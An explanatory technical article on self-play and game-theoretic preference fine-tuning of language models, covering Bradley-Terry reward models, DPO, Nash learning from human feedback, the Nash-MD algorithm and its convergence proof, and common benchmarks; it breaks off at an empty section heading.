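# Self-play methods for preference fine-tuning of language models

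## Preference fine-tuning and two-player games up to 2023

Self-play preference fine-tuning is a family of methods that improve a language model's answers by treating its training as a game between the model and either an earlier version of itself or a second sample from the current version. In most of these methods, a judge compares two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the winning one more likely. The first papers appeared in December 2023 and January 2024. They drew on earlier work on fine-tuning language models with human preferences and on the mathematics of two-player games.

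### Learning from comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by multiplying the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (word fragments). Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$. Training on large amounts of raw text produces a policy that continues text fluently but often doesn't respond the way a user wants. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people supply good responses to a set of prompts and training raises the probability of each next token in those responses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard pipeline, in which this stage comes before any use of preferences.

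Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that a learner working from demonstrations struggles to outdo the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Comparing two attempts is much easier than producing a good one, and the person comparing need not be able to perform the task expertly. In 2011, two groups independently proposed reinforcement learning from such comparisons, an approach later called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

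To learn from comparisons one needs some account of where they come from. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

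Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a one-point lead raises the chance to 73% and a two-point lead to 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. A reward model is a neural network, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model changed to output a single number, that is trained to give the observed winners higher scores than the observed losers.

The last stage of RLHF tunes the policy to produce high-scoring responses. Left to itself, this would go wrong quickly, because the reward model is accurate only for the kind of text on which it was trained. The standard objective therefore contains a penalty for straying:

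$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ moves probability to responses that are unlikely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A small $\eta$ keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In practice, labs optimized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) describes this combination as the main focus of model development in 2022, with the focus moving by 2025 to reasoning models and rewards that a program can verify.

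### The closed-form solution and DPO

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and most of the methods that came later lean on it. Write the objective as a single average, $\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{\pi(y|x)}\big]$. The numerator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum $Z(x)$ gives

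$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)},$$

and the objective becomes $\frac{1}{\eta}\big[\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)\big]$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. So the ideal outcome of RLHF is just the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its score. Take two responses that the reference policy finds equally likely, with scores 1 and 0. With $\eta = 1$ the better one ends up with 73% of the probability, and with $\eta = 5$ with over 99%.

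Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible text. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way around this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\eta}\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, and the awkward $Z(x)$ term is the same for both responses, so it cancels. One can then put the policy itself into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model. For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the DPO loss is

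$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

(The DPO paper writes $\beta$ for $1/\eta$.) Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. Without this weighting, training could make the model degenerate. In experiments on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

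DPO reduced the compute needed for preference fine-tuning, but it kept two features of the older pipeline that game-based methods later tried to change. First, it usually trains once on a fixed set of response pairs, while the policy drifts away from the model that generated them. The obvious remedy is to repeatedly sample from the current policy, label the samples, and train the next policy on them. Second, DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single score per response determines the preference probabilities in every comparison.

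That assumption is strong. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair are one point apart, so the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. Judges who preferred A to C only 60% of the time would violate the model, even though they would still rank the three consistently. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are a more serious problem for Bradley-Terry because no set of scores can satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$.

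Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each judge ranks the answers consistently. Suppose a third of judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model trained on their votes would give the three answers equal scores. A little noise in the data would put one answer slightly ahead, and a policy optimized hard enough for the score would give that answer nearly every time. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) criticize reward models in general on similar grounds, arguing that an arbitrary tie-break can leave a large part of the population dissatisfied. Most tests of how often real judges produce such cycles date from 2025 or later.

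### The preference game

The alternative is to drop the scores and work directly with the comparisons. The preference function $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, and it satisfies $P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1$. A preference model is a network that reads both responses together and estimates this probability, so it can represent a cycle.

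The preference function extends from responses to policies. $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is how often a response drawn from $\pi$ beats one drawn from $\pi'$ when both answer the same randomly drawn prompt. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses this to define a game in which two players each pick a policy. One receives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ and the other $P(\pi' \succ \pi)$. These payoffs always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses.

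Rock-paper-scissors has this structure, with half a point for a draw. The entries below are the row player's payoffs.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | ½ |

No single move is best, because an opponent who knows the move can always beat it, as paper beats rock. A mixed strategy, meaning a probability distribution over moves, does better. Playing each move a third of the time earns half a point per round on average against each move, and so against any mixture of them. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper earns 0.625 points per round on average.

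A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a constant-sum game with finitely many moves has one, provided the players may randomize, and that it does not matter who reveals a strategy first. The preference game is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same responses under the same judge. Any policy scores ½ against itself, so neither player can guarantee more than ½, and by the theorem the value of the game is ½. Finding a Nash equilibrium therefore only requires finding one policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

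A language model samples its responses at random, so its policy is already a mixed strategy. In the example of the three groups of judges, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a third of the probability each, and no other policy can win a majority against it.

Cycles make this equilibrium different from ordinary reward maximization, at least before any KL penalty is added. If some response beats every other response, the equilibrium is to always give that response. Swamy and colleagues note that if a reward function explains all the preferences, the equilibrium is the policy that maximizes the reward. The case for the game as a goal therefore depends heavily on how common cycles are. The theory of repeated play provides a separate case for using the game as a training procedure.

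### Learning to play, and the trouble with the last iterate

A little algebra gives the equilibrium of a game with three moves, but when the moves are all possible texts, one has to learn it by playing. In each round, a player chooses a mixed strategy, sees how well every move would have done, and adjusts. The player's regret is the difference between what the best fixed strategy would have earned over all the rounds and what the player earned. An algorithm is no-regret if the regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does.

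Multiplicative weights is the classic algorithm of this kind. It multiplies the probability of each move by the exponential of that move's payoff and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, P(y \,\succ\, \pi'_t)},$$

where $\pi'_t$ is the opponent's strategy in round $t$. If a player starts from equal thirds and the opponent plays rock, one update with $\eta = 1$ raises paper to about 51% and cuts scissors to about 19%. The same rule turns up in many fields, including the machine learning method AdaBoost, and Arora, Hazan and Kale gathered its variants into a single general algorithm.

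The multiplicative weights update has the same form as the closed-form solution of RLHF. Each step solves a KL-regularized problem in which the reference policy is the current policy and the reward of a response is its probability of beating the opponent. This general scheme is called mirror descent. A lab with tools for the KL-regularized problem can therefore play the preference game by running them repeatedly, resetting the reference to the current policy each time. Most methods since 2023 are variations on this procedure.

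Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, proved that this kind of learning approximately solves a game, and the core of the argument is short. Let both players use a no-regret algorithm for $T$ rounds, and let $\varepsilon$ be the most regret per round that either has at the end. Write $\bar\pi$ and $\bar\pi'$ for the averages of the strategies they used. The first player earned at least as much per round as the best fixed response to $\bar\pi'$ would have, minus $\varepsilon$. The same holds for the second player against $\bar\pi$. Their earnings add up to one, so

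$$\max_y P(y \succ \bar\pi') + \max_y P(y \succ \bar\pi) \;\le\; 1 + 2\varepsilon.$$

Neither maximum can be below ½, because a strategy scores ½ against itself and some response does at least as well against it. Each maximum is therefore at most ½ + 2ε, and both averages approach an equilibrium as ε shrinks.

Freund and Schapire bound how fast ε shrinks. With $n$ possible moves and a well-chosen step size, the regret per round is at most $\sqrt{2\ln n / T} + \ln n / T$. The number of moves enters only through its logarithm, but even the logarithm is large when the moves are texts. Responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give $\ln n \approx 1{,}080$, so the bound guarantees a regret below 0.1 only after more than 200,000 rounds. Published self-play methods run a handful of iterations. They also start from a trained model that already puts its probability on sensible text, so the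 count exaggerates the difficulty, but a convergence theorem of this kind is still little help in predicting the result of three or four iterations.

The guarantee also applies only to the average of all the strategies a player uses along the way, and the player's final strategy may be far from equilibrium. Convergence of the average is called average-iterate convergence, and the stronger property, in which the final strategy itself approaches equilibrium, is called last-iterate convergence. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if one player leans toward rock, the other learns to favor paper, which makes scissors attractive to the first player and then rock attractive to the second. The players keep cycling through the moves, although their average strategies approach an equal mix of the three.

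Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, showed that this cycling is typical of a broad class of no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights, in an idealized continuous-time version. When the game has an equilibrium that uses every move, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which each player always makes the same move. Discrete steps make the behavior worse. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) recounts earlier proofs that multiplicative weights then drifts to the edge of the strategy space, even when the equilibrium lies well inside it. For a language model, the edge would mean giving nearly all the probability to a few responses.

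Cyclic preferences are thus both the best reason to want the equilibrium and the condition under which the simplest algorithm's final model fails to reach it. Using the average instead is awkward because it requires keeping the model from every iteration and picking one at random for each prompt, since averaging the weights of neural networks is not the same as averaging their output distributions. Munos and colleagues give the memory needed to store past policies as a reason to look for algorithms whose last iterate converges. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that such guarantees usually take considerably more work, both in designing the algorithm and in the proof. Common methods add a regularization term, which changes the game being solved, or count the most recent payoffs twice.

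### Duelling bandits and board games

Preference games predate language models. In the duelling bandits problem, which Yisong Yue and colleagues formulated in 2009, a learner tries to find the best option by repeatedly picking two and seeing which one wins. The motivating case was web search, where a user's clicks on a mixture of two rankings show which ranking served the user better but give no absolute score to either. Most early work assumed that there was a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head.

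Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, argued that the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists fails too often to be useful. They took 136 search rankers from a Microsoft dataset, simulated users clicking on the results, and found that the chance of a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as they compared more rankers. They proposed using the von Neumann winner instead, a randomized choice that beats or ties every option. This is the Nash equilibrium of the preference game, and the minimax theorem guarantees that it always exists. Voting theorists had studied the same idea since the 1960s. It also has a practical advantage over choosing the option that wins the most pairwise contests, because adding an exact copy of an option can change that choice but not the von Neumann winner.

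The same experiments somewhat weaken the case for mixing. Across more than a million preference matrices drawn from the search data, no von Neumann winner spread its probability over more than five rankers, and the great majority used one or three. Cycles occurred, but they were small. The users were simulated and the options were search rankers, so the numbers do not carry over to people judging chatbot answers, but they suggest that an equilibrium can use only a few of the many options available.

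To find the winner, Dudík and colleagues ran two copies of a no-regret algorithm against each other, an approach known as sparring. Self-play already had a long history in the games people play. Cai and colleagues attribute the superhuman programs for Go and poker to self-play methods for computing equilibria, and also list Stratego and Diplomacy.

Preference training of language models differs from these cases because its payoff comes from a judge that makes mistakes. In Go the rules decide who has won, so every result is correct even over millions of games of self-play, and a program that keeps beating its past versions is usually getting better at Go. No rule decides which of two essays is better, so preference training uses a learned judge, either a trained preference model or a large language model instructed to compare answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge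 with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, padded answers by having GPT-4 rephrase a numbered list and insert the rephrased copy above the original. As judge, GPT-3.5 wrongly preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. A policy at the exact equilibrium of a game with a judge like GPT-3.5 would presumably pad its answers. More self-play cannot correct the judge's mistakes, because it trains the policy toward whatever the judge rewards.

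### The benchmarks

Papers on self-play fine-tuning report their gains mainly on four benchmarks from 2023 and 2024. Three of these benchmarks use a language model as judge, which brings the same difficulty into the measurement, and later tests exposed weaknesses in all four. The models used as judges and baselines are generations old by late 2026, so the scores show which method beat which at the time but not what current systems can do.

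AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with an answer GPT-4 Turbo wrote, and the score is the average probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. Because the judge tends to choose longer answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then sets the length term to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate has a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, up from 0.94 without the correction.

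MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. GPT-4 grades the answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgements agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agree with one another.

Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from a different version of GPT-4. Arena-Hard's creators reported 98.6% agreement with the Chatbot Arena rankings, at about $20 per evaluation, in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024).

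The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of open models on Hugging Face. It scored models on questions with known answers, so it needed no judge. The first version used six tests: MMLU (school and professional knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths). A second version replaced them with harder tests in 2024, and the leaderboard was retired in March 2025.

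## December 2023: Nash learning from human feedback

In December 2023, Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which fine-tunes a language model to play the preference game instead of maximizing a learned score. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this goal to the von Neumann winner of Dudík and colleagues. Kaufmann and colleagues credit an earlier 2023 paper by Wang and others with first reducing learning from preferences to a search for an equilibrium. The DeepMind team added an algorithm whose final policy provably converges, and tested an approximation of it on a language model.

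### From scores to a preference model

NLHF has two stages, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still presents it in much the same form. The first stage fits a preference model to human comparisons. Munos and colleagues prompt a language model to act as a judge, giving it a text and two summaries and asking it to answer 1 or 2. They use the logistic function to convert one number from the network's output to a value between 0 and 1, and train the network so that this value predicts which summary people chose. The loss for each comparison is $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$. A reward model has the same loss, but its probability is computed from the difference between two separately computed scores.

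The second stage looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The Nash equilibrium of the preference game is the policy that loses least often to its strongest opponent, meaning the opponent that beats it most often.

### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues motivate this goal with a small population. There are three possible answers, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and three types of people. Type 1 always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, type 2 always prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and type 3 always prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. In every other comparison people choose at random. Type 1 makes up a share $1/3 - \varepsilon$ of the population and the other two types $1/3 + \varepsilon/2$ each. Averaging over the types gives

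$$P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \tfrac23 - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad P(y_1 \succ y_3) = P(y_3 \succ y_2) = \tfrac23 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{4},$$

which is a cycle. Now let $\varepsilon = 0.02$, so that type 1 has 31.3% of the population and the others 34.3% each. Against the other two answers, $y_1$ wins 50.75% of the time on average, $y_3$ wins 50% and $y_2$ wins 49.25%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison puts $y_1$ slightly ahead, and a policy that maximizes the score always answers $y_1$. With $\varepsilon = -0.02$ the order reverses, and the same procedure always answers $y_2$. A shift of four percentage points in the share of one type has replaced one answer with another for everybody. The first of these policies is also easy to beat, since an opponent that always answers $y_2$ wins 65.7% of the time.

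The equilibrium barely changes. In a three-way cycle, each answer's equilibrium probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so $y_1$ and $y_2$ each have probability $1/3 + \varepsilon/2$ and $y_3$ has probability $1/3 - \varepsilon$. The probabilities are 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3% when $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and 32.3%, 32.3% and 35.3% when $\varepsilon = -0.02$. Munos and colleagues consider this mixed policy better aligned with a diverse population than a policy that always gives the same answer.

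The contrast is sharper than it would be in practice, because it compares the equilibrium with reward maximization that has no KL penalty. For $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the fitted scores are only about 0.02, 0 and −0.02. Suppose the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability and the penalty has a weight of 0.05, as in the team's RLHF baseline. Then the closed-form solution of RLHF gives $y_1$ about 47%, $y_3$ 32% and $y_2$ 21%. The penalized policy still shifts probability in the wrong direction, but these shares change smoothly, without a jump, as $\varepsilon$ passes through zero.

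The preferences in the example are also odd, because someone of type 1 prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ yet is indifferent between each of them and $y_3$, which no set of personal scores could produce. The argument still holds, because the three groups of consistent judges described earlier produce a cycle with the same two-thirds majorities. A more practical limitation is that the equilibrium picks a response at random. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that whenever no response has a majority over all the others, the equilibrium has to be a mixture of responses, even without a KL penalty. The mixture is the same for everyone, so a person of type 1 is as likely as anyone else to get $y_1$.

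Two further examples do not depend on cycles among responses. In one, the responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and the larger number always wins. A policy that picks evenly from {2, 4, 9} beats one that picks evenly from {1, 6, 8} in five of nine cases. By the same margin, {1, 6, 8} beats {3, 5, 7}, and {3, 5, 7} beats {2, 4, 9}. Three models can therefore form a cycle in a table of win rates even though the judge ranks every answer consistently. The equilibrium of this game is still to always play 9.

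In the other example, the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, with scores of 0 for $y_1$, $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ for $y_2$ and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for $y_3$, but a constraint forces any policy to give $y_1$ twice the probability of $y_2$. Mixing $y_1$ and $y_2$ in that ratio earns an average score of 0.73, slightly more than $y_3$ earns. But $y_3$ beats $y_1$ two thirds of the time and $y_2$ two elevenths of the time, so it beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. This happens because a very high score can raise the average a lot, while the probability of winning can't exceed 1. A KL penalty acts like a soft version of the constraint, so maximizing average reward and maximizing the probability of winning can lead to different policies even when a reward function explains every preference. The margin here is only half a percentage point, so the example shows that the two goals can differ, but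 not that the difference matters in practice.

### Which policy wrote the data

A second argument for preference models is that, when a Bradley-Terry model cannot fit the preferences exactly, its best fit depends on which policy wrote the compared responses. Munos and colleagues prove this. The key step in the proof is that, for each response $y$, the fitted model reproduces the true rate at which $y$ beats the policy that wrote the data. Since the fitted rate rises with the score of $y$, the scores rank responses by how often they beat that policy.

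In the balanced three-type population ($\varepsilon = 0$), if the policy that generated the data gave $y_3$ half the time and $y_1$ and $y_2$ a quarter of the time each, then $y_1$ wins 54% of its comparisons and gets the top score. Fine-tuning moves the policy toward $y_1$. Data from the new policy then contain many examples of $y_1$, so $y_2$ gets the top score, and after another round $y_3$ does. Repeated RLHF could therefore keep cycling through the three responses.

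A preference model estimates a separate probability for each pair of responses. The best estimate for a pair is the share of people who prefer one response to the other, and that share does not depend on how often the pair occurs in the data. Munos and colleagues conclude that a developer could keep the preference model from round to round and update it with new comparisons, but would have to relearn a reward model completely.

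This holds exactly only with unlimited data, a network flexible enough to fit every pair, and pairs that the data contain. With finite data, the estimates are good where comparisons are plentiful and poor elsewhere, so the policy that generated the data still matters. Munos and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the lower dependence on that policy as a "general expectation". Their result also gives no advantage where Bradley-Terry fits well, because the scores are then the same whichever policy generated the data. They trained both kinds of model on one fixed dataset, so their experiments did not test the claim. They measured accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries. A preference model with 3 billion parameters agreed with the human choice up to about 78% of the time, and a reward model of the same size up to about 76%.

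### The regularized game

Because the preference model is unreliable on text unlike its training data, Munos and colleagues add the KL penalty to the game. With a penalty weight $\tau$, the payoff of policy $\pi$ against $\pi'$ becomes

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The regularized game subtracts a penalty from each player's payoff for diverging from the reference policy and adds it to the other player's, so the payoffs still add up to one and the value of the game is still ½. The penalty makes each player's payoff strictly concave in that player's own policy, which guarantees exactly one equilibrium, whereas the original game can have many. For example, if every comparison were a coin flip, every policy would be an equilibrium of the original game, but only the reference policy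 would be an equilibrium of the regularized one.

At the equilibrium, each player's policy must be the best reply to itself. The closed-form solution of RLHF gives the best reply to a fixed opponent, with the probability of winning in place of the score, so the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*_\tau(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{P(y \,\succ\, \pi^*_\tau \mid x)/\tau}.$$

The policy appears on both sides, so this condition has to be solved for the policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls the solution a quantal response equilibrium, an economics term from 1995. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so only a small $\tau$ lets the policy change much. At $\tau = 1$, the exponential can favour one response over another by a factor of at most 2.7. At $\tau = 0.01$, a one-percentage-point lead in win probability gives a factor of 2.7, and a ten-point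 lead gives a factor of 22,000.

The penalty weakens the promise that no policy wins more than half the time. Rearranging the definition gives

$$P(\pi^*_\tau \succ \pi') \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

An opponent that is further from the reference policy than the equilibrium policy is may beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time. With $\tau = 0.008$, an opponent whose KL divergence from the reference is larger by 25 could win up to 70% of the time.

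### Nash-MD and its proof

Nash-MD, short for Nash mirror descent, is the team's algorithm for the regularized game. It keeps a single policy $\pi_t$ and a step size $\eta$. Each update begins by pulling the current policy back toward the reference policy:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}.$$

This is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the two probabilities. If $\eta\tau = 0.1$, a response that has become a million times more likely than it was under the reference policy loses a factor of four, before rescaling. The algorithm then takes a multiplicative-weights step that uses the mixture both as its starting point and as its opponent:

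$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \tilde\pi_t(y)\; e^{\eta\,P(y\,\succ\,\tilde\pi_t)}.$$

Ordinary mirror descent on the same game starts from the same mixture but compares each response against $\pi_t$. It guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies. The only change is to compare against $\tilde\pi_t$ instead, which allows a short proof of last-iterate convergence.

The proof tracks the KL divergence from the equilibrium $\pi^*$ to the current policy (writing $\pi^*$ for $\pi^*_\tau$). Mixing in the reference policy changes that distance in a way one can bound by taking the logarithm of the mixture and applying Jensen's inequality to its normalizing constant:

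$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\tilde\pi_t) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) + \eta\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \eta\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi_t\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A standard bound for mirror descent covers the other half of the update:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\tilde\pi_t) + \eta\big[\tfrac12 - P(\pi^*\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big] + 2\eta^2.$$

The ½ is the mixture's score against itself, and it appears because the mixture is both the starting point and the opponent. When one adds the two inequalities, the penalty terms from the first combine with the bracket in the second to give exactly $\eta\,[\tfrac12 - P_\tau(\pi^* \succ \tilde\pi_t)]$. An equilibrium policy scores at least ½ against every opponent, so this quantity is never positive and one can drop it. That leaves

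$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) + 2\eta^2.$$

Each update removes a fraction $\eta\tau$ of the remaining distance and adds back at most $2\eta^2$. With a constant step size, the bound stalls near $2\eta/\tau$, so the step size has to shrink. Munos and colleagues choose $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$. The first update then brings the distance to at most $2/\tau^2$, and induction gives, after $T$ updates,

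$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{8}{\tau^2\,(T+1)}.$$

This guarantee is weak at the settings people use because the denominator contains $\tau^2$. For $\tau = 0.01$ the right-hand side is $80{,}000/(T+1)$, which stays above 1 until about 80,000 updates. A KL divergence of 1 means, roughly, that the policy gives a typical equilibrium response 37% of the probability it should have. The reference policy itself is never further than $1/(2\tau)$ from the equilibrium, which is 50 at $\tau = 0.01$, and the bound is no tighter than that until about 1,600 updates. In the team's experiment $\tau$ was 0.008 and training ran for 10,000 steps, which would give a bound of 12.5 even if every step were an exact Nash-MD update. Actual convergence may be much faster than the worst case, and later algorithms have guarantees in which the distance shrinks by a constant factor per update.

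### What "tabular" assumes

The theorem covers tabular policies, which Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) define in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* as having a separate parameter for each pair of prompt and response. Raising the probability of one response therefore changes the probabilities of the others only through rescaling. A table for responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about $10^{470}$ entries for each prompt. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm has access to the exact probability that each response beats the mixture and, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, that the preference model is known from the start.

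A neural network shares its parameters across all prompts and responses, so a change that favours one response affects many others. Gradient steps also only approximate the solution to each update, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the resulting errors accumulate from one update to the next. The convergence proof is therefore a reason to try the algorithm on a language model, but it does not guarantee that the algorithm will converge there.

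### Running it on a language model

Munos and colleagues' practical version is Nash-MD-PG, where PG stands for policy gradient. At each step it draws a prompt $x$, samples a response $y$ from the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and a rival response $y'$ from a mixture of $\pi_\theta$ and the reference policy, and moves the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Big(P(y\succ y'\mid x) - \tfrac12 - \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big).$$

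A positive term in parentheses makes $y$ more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting ½ reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. The rival response serves only as a comparison and gets no update. If people could judge each pair as soon as the models wrote it, their judgments could replace the preference model.

This takes a single gradient step where Nash-MD solves for the best policy. The mixture also has its own weight $\beta$, which can be tuned separately from $\tau$. The mixture multiplies the logarithm of the current policy's probability by $1-\beta$ and that of the reference policy's by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the opponent is the current policy, which is pure self-play, and at $\beta = 1$ it is the fixed reference policy, so there is no game. Training with a fixed $\beta$ between these values does not quite reach the equilibrium either.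 *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that when such training converges, the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with penalty weight $\tau/(1-\beta)$ instead of $\tau$, while the trained policy is the best reply to the mixture. For $\beta = 0.125$ and $\tau = 0.008$ the altered weight is 0.0091, so the discrepancy is small.

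Sampling exactly from the geometric mixture would require a normalizing constant that sums over all possible texts, and choosing one of the two models at random for each response would give an arithmetic mixture instead. Munos and colleagues therefore mix the two models' next-token probabilities, rescale them, and draw one token at a time. Because the rescaling depends on the tokens so far, the resulting distribution differs from the one in the theorem, and they leave the size of the difference to future work. The method also has to run both networks for every token of the rival response. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their comparison of game-based methods on a 4-billion-parameter model because this sampling made the existing implementation too slow, at an estimated 1,000 or so GPU-hours per configuration.

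Nash-EMA-PG avoids the mixture by using an opponent whose parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's past parameters. The idea comes from fictitious play, a 1950s procedure in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies. Averaging parameters only approximates averaging the policies, but it requires storing one copy of the network instead of hundreds.

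### The summarization experiment

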